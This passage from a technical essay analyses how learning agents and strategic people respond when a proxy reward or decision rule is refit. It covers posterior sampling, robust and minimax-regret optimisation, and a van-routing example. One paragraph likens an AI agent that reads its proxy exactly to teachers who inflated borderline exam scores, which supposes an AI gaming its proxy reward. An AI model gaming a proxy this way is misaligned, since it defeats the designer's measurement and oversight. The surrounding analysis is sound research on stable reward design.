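Data privacy researchers rely on the same smoothness. *Differential privacy* requires that changing one person's record alter the probability of any output by no more than a fixed factor, so that an outsider can infer little about that person from the output. In *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling*, Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues (2013) consider a statistician who answers questions about confidential data. They point out that the answer that maximizes expected utility cannot be differentially private, because it is deterministic. Answers based on samples from the posterior can be differentially private under certain conditions on the prior and the likelihood. *Privacy for Free* (2015) similarly observes that a single posterior sample provides some privacy without added noise if the log-likelihood is bounded.

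*On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis* (2016) gives a version that applies easily to preference data. If swapping one record changes the log-likelihood by at most C under every hypothesis, the probability of drawing any given sample from the posterior changes by at most a factor of e^(2C). One C comes from the likelihood and the other from the constant that makes the posterior sum to 1. Suppose every reward in an agent's posterior gives each answer in a comparison a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. Reversing one recorded preference then changes the probability of any policy by at most a factor of 1.5 and shifts at most 20 percent of the total probability between policies. The guarantee is this tight only because such comparisons carry little information, so learning and robustness conflict here too.

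### One draw or many

The bound applies to the distribution over policies, but a deployed agent follows one policy at a time. How much of the smoothness appears in the designer's data depends on how often the agent samples a reward.

Suppose the agent draws one reward per deployment and every van follows the resulting policy. With σ = 0.8 and no vans on road A, the whole fleet takes A in the next round with probability 0.73. If it does, the gap becomes −1/2, and the fleet returns to B in the following round with probability 0.73. The probability of finding the fleet on A converges to 1/2, as the theory predicts, but the fleet keeps switching roads in 73 percent of rounds. The designer may have data from thousands of vans, but all of them followed the same draw from the agent's posterior.

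A designer in this position can average across rounds instead. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a procedure in which the designer takes a small step after each deployment rather than refitting completely, and the steps shrink over time. The proxy then converges even if each round yields a single sample, again provided that ε < γ/β. In the van example, the posted gap would settle near zero, but the fleet would still crowd onto one road in every round, with each road about equally likely.

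If the agent instead draws a new reward for each episode, such as one day's routes, a deployment of many episodes averages over many draws. With 100 episodes per deployment, A's share differs from Φ(x/σ) by a random error with standard deviation up to 0.05. Each error carries over into the next round at about half its size, so in the long run the share varies around 1/2 with standard deviation about 0.06. With 10,000 episodes per deployment, the long-run standard deviation is about 0.006.

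Drawing a reward even more often can make an agent's behavior more sensitive to its initial beliefs. Simchowitz and colleagues study agents that redraw at every step of an episode and learn from the reward as they go. If the agent's initial beliefs change by a total variation distance Δ, its distribution over whole trajectories of H steps changes by at most 2HΔ. The factor H comes from making H separate draws, and the factor 2 allows for the two sets of beliefs to diverge as evidence arrives. With Δ = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is 1, which permits a complete change of behavior. If the agent instead draws one reward and keeps it for the whole episode, the bound is 0.01, because its policy depends on a single draw.

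For rewards between 0 and 1, wrong initial beliefs reduce reward by at most 2H²Δ. Simchowitz and colleagues construct beliefs for which the loss is about H²Δ/2, so the growth with H is not an artifact of the proof, though it is partly a feature of worst cases.

If many copies of an agent ran at the same time, each with its own independent draw, the designer would get smooth data in every round. Suppose each copy's draw differs from the posted gap x by a shared error c, the same for all copies and all rounds, plus a normal private error with standard deviation s. The share of copies on road A is then Φ((x + c)/s), and its steepest slope is 1/(s√(2π)). The shared error shifts the curve sideways without flattening it, so the guarantee requires s alone to exceed 0.40. If the total standard deviation is 0.8, at least a quarter of the variance must be private.

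Copies of one AI system don't automatically vary in their beliefs. They run on the same weights, so they have the same beliefs about what the designer wants and make the same mistakes. If the reward was sampled during training, every copy inherits the same sample. Different prompts and random word choice make copies of a language model behave differently, but their behavior still varies around a single shared policy, and different prompts may all lead to the same misreading of the reward. A developer could deliberately create variation private to each copy by giving each one a separately sampled reward, but reward models fitted to the same human comparisons would still share any errors in those comparisons. How smoothly a real fleet of copies responds depends on how much of its variance is private to each copy, which has to be measured.

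### People who disagree about the rule

Human populations vary in this way naturally. Jagadeesan and colleagues capture this variation in a *noisy response* model, which they propose in place of the assumption that applicants are perfectly informed. Each applicant sees the rule θ plus their own normally distributed error, with standard deviation σ, and responds optimally to what they see. As a result, some applicants overshoot the real cutoff and others stop short of it.

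This is mathematically equivalent to posterior sampling, with each person acting with full confidence on one draw from a distribution centered on the true rule. The earlier argument about planners therefore applies. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that when the rule changes from θ to θ′, the distribution of responses moves by at most ‖θ − θ′‖/(2σ), and the normal formula above tightens the constant from 0.5 to 0.40. They also prove that a smooth aggregate response guarantees a locally stable rule, one whose performance on the data it produces cannot be improved by small adjustments. The guarantee holds even if some applicants never react, which was enough to eliminate stability when the rest were perfectly informed.

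The variation has to be in what people believe about the rule. If applicants differ only in how hard it is for them to change their features, each still aims exactly at the cutoff or stays put, and that difficulty affects only who moves. Applicants who optimize approximately may overshoot, but they never stop just short of the cutoff, so a gap remains below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues also reject the simpler option of adding noise to the responses, because some applicants would then put more effort into changing their features than a pass is worth to them.

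Disagreement between people also smooths behavior more reliably than doubt within each person. In an example from the previous section, an applicant with a score of 0 believed that the cutoff was normally distributed around c with standard deviation 0.2, and abruptly gave up when c passed 0.64. If everyone in a population shares that belief, they all give up at the same point. If each applicant is instead certain of the cutoff, but their opinions are normally distributed around c with the same standard deviation, then those who believe the cutoff is below 1 climb. Their share of the population is about Φ((1 − c)/0.2), which falls smoothly from 96 percent at c = 0.64 to 50 percent at c = 1 and 16 percent at c = 1.2.

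Jagadeesan and colleagues collect evidence from several settings that people behave like this. Besides the unbroken distribution of credit scores from 2003, they cite Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder's study of restaurant ratings. Yelp rounds ratings to the nearest half star, and the displayed rating affects how many customers come, so a restaurant just below a rounding threshold has a reason to post a fake review. Anderson and Magruder found no significant break in the distribution of restaurants at the thresholds.

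High school exit exams in New York did produce a jump. Thomas Dee and colleagues found that scores piled up just above the passing marks because teachers who graded the exams raised the scores of students who had narrowly failed. After reforms around 2012 removed most of the teachers' opportunity to do this, the jump disappeared, although students still had the same incentive to pass.

In a field experiment in Kenya, Daniel Björkegren and colleagues tested how people respond to a rule. Participants earned money if a phone app classified them as high earners. Those who saw the rule's exact weights tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see the weights often changed it in the wrong direction.

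The credit scores and restaurant ratings are weaker evidence than the experiment. Their distributions would also show no break if hardly anyone were trying to reach the cutoff, and Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders use different cutoffs and look at more than the score. The exams are more informative because the same rule produced both outcomes. The teachers knew the passing mark and could set the score to the exact point, while the students could only study. An AI agent that can read its proxy precisely and controls its own output is more like the teachers.

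### Random payoffs as a penalty

Economists who study learning in games encountered the problem of jumps much earlier. In *fictitious play*, a model from 1951, each player responds optimally to the average of the opponents' past moves, so a small change in beliefs can make a player switch moves. A later version adds a random shock to each player's payoffs in every period, which makes the average response smooth. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2002) proves that such shocks have the same effect on choice probabilities as a fixed penalty.

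Let u be the list of estimated rewards, one for each option. An agent adds a random shock to every entry and takes the option with the highest total. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that its choice probabilities are exactly those of a second agent, which has no shocks and directly chooses the list of probabilities y that maximizes

y·u − V(y).

Here V is a strictly convex function that becomes infinitely steep as the probability of any option approaches zero, so it penalizes concentrated choices. The theorem holds for practically any smooth distribution of shocks, as long as the distribution doesn't depend on u. Posterior sampling meets this condition when a refit moves the center of the posterior without changing its shape.

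The proof starts from W(u), the average of the highest total payoff. Slightly raising one option's reward helps only when the agent picks that option, so the slope of W in that direction is the probability of picking it. W is also convex, so its Legendre transform gives a penalty V, and the choice probabilities maximize average reward minus V.

For softmax, the penalty V is the negative of the entropy bonus, divided by k. For the posterior sampler on two roads, it is V(p) = −σφ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. This penalty is lowest at an even split and rises toward either extreme. Its curvature is at least σ√(2π), which gives the familiar limit of 1/(σ√(2π)) on the slope of p. V plays the same role as the overtime cost in the earlier example of a divided fleet.

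Because of this equivalence, an agent that controls something divisible, such as a fleet of vans, can avoid the problem of the single draw. It can maximize y·u − V(y) and send the resulting fraction of vans along each road. The data are then smooth in every round, without sampling or independent copies. An agent that has to make one indivisible choice must still randomize to carry out the same plan.

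The converse fails when there are four or more options. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that the penalty −Σ ln yⱼ then produces choice probabilities that no distribution of random shocks can reproduce. Penalties can therefore produce smooth behavior that random payoffs cannot, and an agent that guards against worst-case rewards can acquire a penalty without drawing anything at random.

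## Optimizing against the worst reward in a set

A robust agent does not assign probabilities to the possible rewards. It has an *uncertainty set* U, the collection of rewards it guards against, and it solves the *maximin* problem. That is, it chooses the policy whose worst-case reward over the set is highest:

max over policies of min over R in U of Σ d(s, a)R(s, a),

where d is the policy's occupancy measure and the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. It helps to imagine an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the reward in U that pays it least. Expected reward was linear in d, which is why the expected-reward maximizer jumped. The adversary can pick a different reward for each policy, so the worst-case reward can curve with d.

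### The worst case as a penalty

Suppose U consists of the estimated reward R̂ plus any error e from a fixed set E. The worst-case reward of a policy is then

Σ d(s, a)R̂(s, a) − max over e in E of Σ d(s, a)(−e(s, a)).

The first term is the estimated reward, and the second is the most the adversary can subtract from this policy's reward. Maximizing the worst-case reward over the set is therefore the same as maximizing the estimated reward minus a penalty. The penalty is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions, and it stays the same when a refit changes R̂ but not E. Hofbauer and Sandholm derived the same form from random payoffs, but the derivation here involves no randomness.

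Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) proved this in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* for agents that act over many steps, with a separate error set for each state. If the error set in state s is a Euclidean ball of radius α, the penalty there is α‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of action probabilities. With four actions, this length is 1 if the agent always takes the same action and 1/2 if it chooses each action with equal probability.

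Their main interest was speed. On a five-by-five grid, evaluating one policy took 54.8 seconds when a program solved the adversary's problem at every step, and 0.02 seconds with the equivalent penalty. Finding the best policy took about 119 seconds and 0.03 seconds respectively. (These tests also allowed for errors in where actions lead, which adds a second term to the penalty.)

The equivalence also helps explain smooth behavior. Derman and colleagues use a standard result from convex analysis, that if the penalty is strongly convex, the best action probabilities are a Lipschitz function of the action values. The shape of E determines how the penalty curves, and therefore whether a robust agent behaves smoothly.

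### Softmax as a robust agent

In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) work in the other direction, starting from penalties already in common use and finding the uncertainty sets they correspond to. One such penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), which measures how far the policy π is from a reference policy π₀. In RLHF, π₀ is usually the language model before training on the reward. If the penalty has weight 1/k, the best policy is proportional to π₀(a)exp(kQ(a)), which is softmax with inverse temperature k when π₀ is uniform.

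Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of action a, with a negative value meaning an increase. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the KL penalty protects the agent against every change that satisfies

Σ π₀(a) exp(kΔ(a)) ≤ 1

in each state. The adversary cannot lower one reward without raising another, since the sum would then exceed 1.

In one example, two actions have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, and the reference policy is uniform. At k = 1, the agent takes the better action with probability 0.57. The adversary's best reply lowers the 1.1 reward by 0.14 and raises the 0.8 reward by 0.16, making both 0.96. At k = 10, the agent takes the better action with probability 0.95, and the adversary makes both rewards 1.04.

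The rewards are equal because, as in game theory, a player who mixes two actions in equilibrium must be indifferent between them. Brekelmans and colleagues confirmed the same pattern in every state of a small grid world. This indifference explains how an exact optimizer can respond gradually. Xu showed that policies jump when a refit moves the reward past a tie between actions. But this agent's worst-case reward always leaves the actions it mixes tied, and after each refit the agent adjusts its probabilities just enough to keep them tied.

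The inverse temperature k sets the size of the uncertainty set. Under the constraint, the adversary can lower the reward of action a by at most ln(1/π₀(a))/k. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of one in a million, this limit is 1.4 at k = 10 and 0.0014 at k = 10,000, the value implied by the penalty weight in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. A KL penalty that light protects against only very small errors in the reward model.

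Derman and colleagues also found reward sets that correspond to the entropy and KL penalties, but their sets are intervals whose lower limits depend on the policy's own probabilities. Brekelmans and colleagues give a larger set that stays fixed as the policy changes, so it can be compared with the other sets in this section. They also explain an earlier finding that a larger entropy bonus could make an agent less robust. An entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty with a uniform reference only by a constant, so the best policy is the same. But the constant shifts the set enough to exclude the original reward, and the adversary's worst reward is then never below the original.

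### Balls around the estimate

The simplest uncertainty set to specify is a ball: every reward function within a distance α of the estimate, where α is the *robustness radius*. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, worked out the penalty for a ball that covers all state-action pairs together. They measure distance with an L_j norm,

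‖e‖_j = (Σ |e(s, a)|^j)^(1/j).

The L₂ norm is ordinary length, the L₁ norm is the sum of the absolute errors, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute error. The worst-case reward of a policy is then

Σ d(s, a)R̂(s, a) − α‖d‖_j′, where 1/j + 1/j′ = 1.

The norm with exponent j′ is called the dual norm. By Hölder's inequality, Σ d(s, a)e(s, a) is at least −‖e‖_j‖d‖_j′, and the formula follows because some error in the ball reaches this bound. In the L₂ case, the adversary reaches it by subtracting αd(s, a)/‖d‖₂ from the reward of each state-action pair. The reduction is largest for the pairs the agent visits most, so the agent can reduce the penalty by spreading its behavior more evenly across pairs.

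A separate ball in each state is easier to compute with, but it gives the adversary a full budget α in every state at once. Gadot and colleagues compared the two designs on small random problems with 5 to 15 states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.99. They tested each trained policy on 1,000 rewards drawn from a normal distribution with correlated errors, which neither agent knew about, and averaged the worst 5 percent of results. The single ball gave better results in these bad cases, and its results depended less on α. Some of that stability may come from the scale of α, since with 15 states the separate balls allow a total error of √15 α, almost four times what the single ball allows.

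They also trained agents on two standard simulated tasks, driving a car out of a valley by building up speed and making a four-legged robot run forward. A penalty applied within a certain range of actions for the car and of positions for the robot. The range was 1 in training and varied in testing from 0 to 2 for the car and from 0 to 4 for the robot. The robustness radius was 0.005 for the car and 0.05 for the robot, and each experiment used ten random seeds. When the range was far from its training value, the robust agent outscored both an ordinary agent and one trained on many ranges.

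The robust agent also outscored the ordinary one on the unchanged training reward. Protection against worse rewards cannot explain that, and Gadot and colleagues point out that regularization often improves average performance. The experiments also provide little evidence about smoothness, because they changed the reward while holding each policy fixed. A test of smoothness would retrain the agent on a slightly different reward and measure how much the policy changed.

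### How the shape of the set affects the response

In the two-road example, the smoothness of an agent that guards against a ball can be worked out exactly. If the agent takes road A with probability p, its occupancy measure is the pair (p, 1 − p). Up to a constant, it maximizes

px − α‖(p, 1 − p)‖_j′,

where x is the estimated gap between A and B.

With an L∞ ball, each road's reward can independently be wrong by up to α. The dual norm of the policy is p + (1 − p), which is always 1, so the penalty is the same for every policy. The agent therefore behaves as if it had no uncertainty, and p jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.

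With an L₁ ball, the absolute values of the two errors sum to at most α, so the penalty is α times the larger of p and 1 − p. Moving from an even split toward A raises the expected reward by x and the penalty by α per unit of probability. The agent therefore keeps p at exactly 1/2 while the gap is smaller than α, and p jumps to 0 or 1 when the gap reaches α.

With an L₂ ball, the penalty is α√(p² + (1 − p)²). Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

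x = α(2p − 1)/√(p² + (1 − p)²),

and solving for p gives

p = 1/2 + x/√(8α² − 4x²)

for gaps up to α, beyond which p is 0 or 1. If α = 1 and x = 0.5, for example, p is 0.69. The adversary then lowers A's reward by 0.91 and B's by 0.41, which cancels the gap. The slope of p is 0.35/α at the tie and rises to 1/α just before the agent commits to one road, so the Lipschitz constant is 1/α.

In the remaining case, each road's reward has its own independent interval, with half-width a for A and b for B. The adversary picks the lower end of both intervals whatever the agent does. The agent compares the two lower bounds and takes the road with the higher one, so p is a step at x = a − b. Derman and colleagues prove in general that an agent facing independent intervals has a deterministic optimal policy.

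| Uncertainty set | Penalty | Probability p of taking A | Lipschitz constant of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ ball | α | jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 | none |
| L₁ ball | α times the larger of p and 1 − p | 0, then 1/2, then 1, with jumps at x = −α and x = α | none |
| L₂ ball | α√(p² + (1 − p)²) | rises continuously from 0 at x = −α to 1 at x = α | 1/α |
| Independent intervals | ap + b(1 − p) | jumps from 0 to 1 at x = a − b | none |
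| KL set, uniform reference | KL divergence divided by k | softmax, 1/(1 + e^(−kx)) | k/4 |

In a plot with A's reward on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, the uncertainty set is a region around the estimate. While the agent mixes the two roads, the worst case gives them equal rewards, so it lies where the region's lower-left edge crosses the diagonal. Brekelmans and colleagues observe that the slope of the edge at this point gives the ratio of the agent's action probabilities.

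A refit that changes x slides the region across the diagonal, which moves the crossing point along the region's edge. On a disc (the L₂ ball), the slope of the edge changes gradually, so the probabilities do too. The L₁ ball is a diamond. Its lower-left edge is straight, so p stays constant until the crossing point reaches a corner, where the slope changes abruptly. The L∞ ball is a square, and independent intervals form a rectangle. In both, all of the change happens at a single corner.

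Corners therefore cause jumps, and straight edges make the agent unresponsive between them. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* has this problem because it planned for the worst of several sampled rewards. A finite list of rewards has the same worst cases as the polygon (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) that encloses them, and that shape has only corners and flat sides. If a refit shifts all the sampled rewards together, the robot's policy will stay the same for some shifts and jump for others.

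Removing the corners does not guarantee a finite Lipschitz constant. For L_j balls with j between 1 and 2, p has no jumps, but its slope grows without limit as the gap approaches α. For finite j of 2 or more, the slope is bounded, though the bound grows without limit as j increases and the ball approaches a square.

These results assume that the adversary chooses the reward before the agent's random choice is made. If the adversary chose afterward, mixing would offer no protection. Each road would be worth its own worst-case reward, and the agent would take the better one. The order matters less for a fleet of vans, because the agent can send a fraction p of them along road A without randomizing.

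### More states and actions

The L₂ result extends to any number of states and actions as long as refits change only the reward and not where actions lead. Let n be the number of state-action pairs and T = 1/(1 − η), the total of d(s, a) over all pairs, which is the same for every policy. The bound comes from the curvature of the penalty α‖d‖₂:

1. The length ‖d‖₂ has no curvature in the direction of d itself, since doubling d just doubles its length. In any other direction v of length 1, its curvature is sin²(φ)/‖d‖₂, where φ is the angle between v and d.
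2. A change from one policy to another leaves the total T unchanged, so the entries of v sum to zero. Such a v cannot point straight along d, and one can show that sin²(φ) is at least T²/(n‖d‖₂²).
3. Since ‖d‖₂ is at most T, the curvature of the length is at least 1/(nT), and the curvature of the penalty is at least α/(nT).

As with the divided fleet in the section on expected reward, the best choice moves no farther than the change in the slope of the objective divided by its curvature. If a refit changes the reward function from R̂ to R̂′, the optimal occupancy measure therefore moves by at most

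‖d − d′‖₂ ≤ n/(α(1 − η)) · ‖R̂ − R̂′‖₂.

For two options and a single step (η = 0), the bound is 2/α. The two-road agent reaches this bound just before it commits, so the bound cannot be improved in general. The discount factor appears only because d sums to 1/(1 − η). If we measure behavior by the share of discounted time spent on each state-action pair, the constant is n/α however far ahead the agent plans. The bound applies to the agent's overall behavior, so its policy in a rarely visited state can still change sharply, but such a state contributes little to the designer's data.

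The factor n is a more serious problem. Suppose A competes with 99 other roads that are all equally good, and its proxy reward is higher than each of theirs by x. The agent puts half its traffic on A when x is 0.985α and all of it when x reaches α. A change of only 0.015α in the proxy therefore moves half the fleet, and a designer would find it hard to tell this from a jump. The response is this steep because the curvature of the L₂ penalty is weakest when behavior is concentrated on one option. A quadratic penalty has constant curvature, so it avoids the problem. In a language model, n counts every possible continuation of every possible text, so the bound guarantees nothing useful.

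### A default with a known reward

The smooth response disappears if one option has a known reward. Suppose the agent can do nothing, which certainly earns zero, or act, with an estimated reward r that may be wrong by up to α. If it acts with probability p, its worst-case reward is

p(r − α).

This is linear in p, so the agent never acts while r is below α and always acts once r is above it. Robustness makes the agent more cautious by raising the threshold for acting from 0 to α, but the jump is just as large. The two-road agent with an L₂ ball behaved smoothly because moving traffic off A exposed it to possible errors about B, so spreading the risk protected it best. Here the agent can avoid all risk by doing nothing, so it has no reason to spread the risk.

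Changing the shape of the set does not remove the jump between doing nothing and acting. Suppose the agent has several uncertain options, spends a share t of its choices on them, and does nothing otherwise. For any fixed division of that share, the reward is proportional to t under every reward in the set, so the worst case is t times some number w. The agent finds the division with the highest w, then sets t to 0 if w is negative and to 1 if w is positive. With two uncertain options that both have estimate r and share an L₂ ball of radius α, the agent switches from doing nothing to an even mix of the two when r passes 0.71α. The mix may vary smoothly from then on.

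Softmax responds smoothly to r only because its uncertainty set allows the adversary to raise the reward for doing nothing. If the set fixes that reward at its known value of zero and the reference policy is uniform, the constraint of Brekelmans and colleagues prevents the adversary from lowering the other reward at all, so the agent again jumps at r = 0.

This matters because a cautious design naturally includes a known default. An agent that doubts its reward should have a safe option, such as stopping or handing the decision to a person. The more certain the designer makes the default's value, the more abruptly a maximin agent will leave it. Some uncertainty about the default makes the response continuous, but with only a little uncertainty the response is still steep. If the error in the default's reward can be a tenth as large as the error in the alternative's, the response curve is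 almost the same as for the 99 equal roads, with a slope of up to 100/α. The other way to avoid the abrupt switch is to use a different criterion, such as minimax regret, which compares each choice with the best one in hindsight.

### Applicants who prepare for the worst

People who adapt to a decision rule can face the same structure, since they can stay as they are at no cost. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) study a company or agency that discloses a set of possible classifiers and privately uses one of them. Each applicant can change their features at a cost of c per unit of distance. A positive decision counts as 1 and a negative one as −1, and applicants maximize their worst-case outcome over the disclosed set, minus the cost of changing.

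An applicant gains 2 by turning a certain rejection into a certain acceptance, and gains nothing in the worst case by satisfying only some of the classifiers. Applicants therefore move only if some point that every classifier accepts lies within 2/c of them, and they go to the nearest such point. A small change in the disclosed set can switch an applicant between staying put and moving the full distance.

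If the classifiers differ only in their cutoff, maximin applicants treat the strictest cutoff as certain. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that this is equivalent to ordinary strategic classification with a higher cost of moving. In Cohen and colleagues' example, a test's cutoff could be 1.8 or 2, and the test classified essentially everyone correctly when applicants maximized expected reward. Maximin applicants would ignore the lower cutoff, so everyone above 1 would move up to 2, as if they knew the cutoff, and accuracy would fall back to 55 percent.

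Classifiers that weigh the features differently are more useful to the designer. In one simulation, Hikri and Rosenfeld's method reached 88.4 percent accuracy with a single disclosed classifier, 94.5 percent with two and 99.2 percent with three. The extra classifiers reshaped the region that applicants had to reach, so that those who gave up were mostly unqualified. With census data on employment and simulated applicants, accuracy rose and then leveled off as the method was allowed to disclose a wider range of weights. When the designer instead trained a classifier for full disclosure and added the range afterward, accuracy soon fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Every applicant still followed the same all-or-nothing rule, so none of these gains came from a smoother response.

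Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, consider a designer who draws a new classifier for each decision and discloses the probabilities. Applicants maximize expected reward, so some change just enough to satisfy one of two equally likely classifiers, which gives them a 50 percent chance of being accepted. This adds an intermediate option between satisfying both classifiers and not changing at all, though each applicant still switches abruptly between options.

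They also found that people can overcome their uncertainty about a fixed classifier by sharing their results. On a credit card fraud dataset, applicants who pooled the outcomes of up to 100 decisions learned enough about a concealed classifier to reduce its accuracy to the level under full disclosure. Geary and Gouk report the same pattern for maximin applicants once they can tell the candidate classifiers apart, although they have to probe the classifier deliberately when moving takes little effort. Applicants could not learn to evade the randomized classifier, because past decisions did not reveal its next draw.

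## Minimizing the worst regret

A maximin agent leaves a safe default abruptly because it considers only how badly acting could turn out, and gives no weight to what it forgoes by doing nothing. Regret counts both. The *regret* of a policy under a reward function R is its shortfall from the best that any policy could earn under R. If V*(R) is that best total, a policy with occupancy measure d has regret

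V*(R) − Σ d(s, a)R(s, a).

A *minimax-regret* agent chooses the policy whose largest regret over the uncertainty set is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the criterion in 1951, and economists who study policy choice now use it widely. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests reading the worst regret as the largest bill a government might face if it had to compensate everyone it assigned to the wrong program.

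The criterion differs from maximin only in the term V*(R), which doesn't depend on the policy. An agent that averaged regret over a posterior would therefore still rank policies by expected reward and still switch abruptly between them. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2024) confirms this for the choice between two treatments. The term matters when the agent minimizes its worst-case regret, because it changes which reward is worst for a given policy.

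### Balancing two possible errors

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) considers a planner who divides a population between two treatments and knows the average benefit of each only within bounds. Suppose treatment A cures between 40 and 60 percent of patients, and treatment B between 30 and 90 percent. B's advantage over A then lies between L = −30 and U = 50 percentage points.

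Let p be the share of patients who get B. If B is better by U, the planner loses U on each patient who got A, so the regret is (1 − p)U. If B is worse by −L, the regret is −pL. Advantages between these extremes cause less regret. The first error shrinks as p grows and the second increases, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

(1 − p)U = −pL, which gives p = U/(U − L).

In the example, B gets 62.5 percent of the patients and the worst regret is 18.75 points. It would be 30 points if everyone got B and 50 if everyone got A.

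Other planners would give every patient the same treatment. A planner who maximized expected welfare with uniform beliefs over each range would compare the midpoints (50 and 60) and give everyone B. A maximin planner would compare the lower bounds (40 and 30) and give everyone A. If new data lowered B's whole range by slightly more than 10 points, the expected-welfare planner would switch everyone to A. If the data raised it by slightly more than 10, the maximin planner would switch everyone to B. Under minimax regret, the share of patients given B would change only to about 50 percent in the first case and 75 percent in the second.

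Hedging does not help the maximin planner, as with the independent intervals in the previous section, but the case that produces the worst regret depends on how the planner divides the patients. If nearly all of them get B, regret is greatest when B is at its lower bound and A is at its upper bound, and the reverse is true if nearly all get A. Hedging reduces the larger of these two losses. If the planner has to give everyone the same treatment, however, the minimax-regret choice also switches abruptly from one treatment to the other as the bounds change.

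### The two roads and the safe default

In the van example, suppose the agent knows that the true gap lies within u of the posted gap x. Then U = x + u and L = x − u, and road A's share is

p = (x + u)/(2u)

for gaps between −u and u, and 0 or 1 outside that range. The slope is 1/(2u), so the loop is sure to settle if u exceeds 1/2. With u = 1, A's share runs 0, 0.75, 0.38, 0.56, 0.47, 0.52 and approaches 1/2. With u = 0.6 it also settles, but slowly: 0, 0.92, 0.15, 0.79, 0.26, 0.70. With u at 1/2 or below, a loop that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 1.

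Corners in the uncertainty set make a maximin agent jump, but they don't make a regret-minimizing agent jump. With two roads, regret depends on the rewards only through the gap between them, so only the range of that gap matters. Its half-width, u, is a + b for independent intervals with half-widths a and b. For a ball of radius α, u is 2α under the L∞ norm, √2·α under L₂, and α under L₁. The response is a straight ramp in every case. For the L₂ ball, its slope is 0.35/α throughout, while the maximin agent's slope is 0.35/α at the tie and rises to 1/α.

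A safe default is the case in which one interval has zero width. Suppose doing nothing earns exactly zero, and acting has an estimated reward r that may be wrong by up to α. The agent then acts with probability

p = (r + α)/(2α),

which is continuous in r. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, study the same problem for a policy maker who has trial results from one population and must decide for another, where the effect may differ by a limited amount. With α = 1 and r = 0.5, a maximin agent never acts, an expected-reward maximizer always acts, and the minimax-regret agent acts 75 percent of the time.

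This smoothness makes the agent less cautious. At r = −0.5, it still acts 25 percent of the time, although it estimates that acting does harm and knows that doing nothing is safe. A designer could count regret from harmful action κ times as heavily as regret from missed benefits, an asymmetry of the kind that Aleksey Tetenov studied in 2012. The probability of acting becomes

p = (r + α)/(r + α + κ(α − r)).

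With κ = 5, the agent acts only 6 percent of the time at r = −0.5, but the steepest slope rises from 1/(2α) to 5/(2α). As κ grows without limit, the agent approaches the maximin agent, whose behavior jumps at r = α.

### More than two options

The guarantee of a smooth ramp does not extend to three options. Suppose three roads have independent errors of up to α, and A's estimated reward exceeds each of the others' by x. If A gets a share p and the others split the rest, the two largest regrets are

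- (1 − p)(x + 2α), if A turns out best and the others are at their worst, and
- α + p(α − x), if one of the others turns out best and the remaining two roads are at their worst.

While x is below α, the first falls with p and the second rises, and they are equal at p = (1 + x/α)/3. Once x passes α, both fall as p rises, so A's share jumps from 2/3 to 1. With 99 equal competitors, the same calculation gives a jump from 2 percent to 100 percent when x passes about 0.02α. In that situation, the maximin agent with an L₂ ball responded very steeply but continuously.

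The safe default has the same problem if there are two ways to act. Suppose each has estimated reward r, with independent errors of up to α, and the agent divides its actions equally between them. If one turns out as good as possible and the other as bad as possible, the errors cancel, and an agent that acts with total probability t earns tr. The better option would have earned r + α, so the regret is r + α − tr. This rises with t when r is negative and falls with t when r is positive, so the agent does nothing while r is below zero and always acts once r is above it. (When r is positive, the regret is never larger if both options turn out badly.) If the two options shared a single error, the ramp would return.

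Minimax regret therefore removes the jump between a default and one uncertain alternative, but not always the jump between a default and several alternatives. A capable agent usually has many ways to act, so whether the errors in their estimated rewards are shared or independent matters as much as the size of those errors.

### Noisy estimates

So far the agent has known the bounds exactly. Now suppose the posted gap x is a noisy reading of a measurable gap μ, with a normal error of standard deviation σ, and the true gap lies within u of μ. More data would reduce σ but not u. Before seeing the reading, the agent chooses a rule that turns each possible reading into a share for road A. To judge a rule, it averages the regret over the noise and takes the worst case of that average over μ and the true gap.

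Jörg Stoye solved this problem in 2012, and Kohei Yata later extended the solution to several readings at once. As Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, report the result, the step rule is optimal when u is at most √(π/2)·σ, or about 1.25σ. The agent then sends every van down the road that the reading favors, as if there were no ambiguity. Above that threshold, the rule

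p = Φ(x/s), with s² = 2u²/π − σ²,

is optimal.

For a fixed μ, noise alone makes the step rule pick A with probability Φ(μ/σ), which has slope 0.40/σ at the tie. With μ known exactly, the minimax-regret share has slope 1/(2u). The threshold is u = 1.25σ, where these slopes are equal. Below it, noise already produces more hedging than the agent needs. Above it, the minimax-regret rule adds just enough hedging to bring the average slope at the tie down to 1/(2u).

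Noise in the reading hedges the agent's regret on average, but it does not smooth the refitting loop. Every van responds to the same posted gap, so under the step rule a small refit still moves the whole fleet. Under the rule Φ(x/s), convergence requires s > 0.40, which means u² > 1/4 + πσ²/2. With no noise, this reduces to the earlier condition u > 1/2, but with σ = 0.5, u must exceed 0.80.

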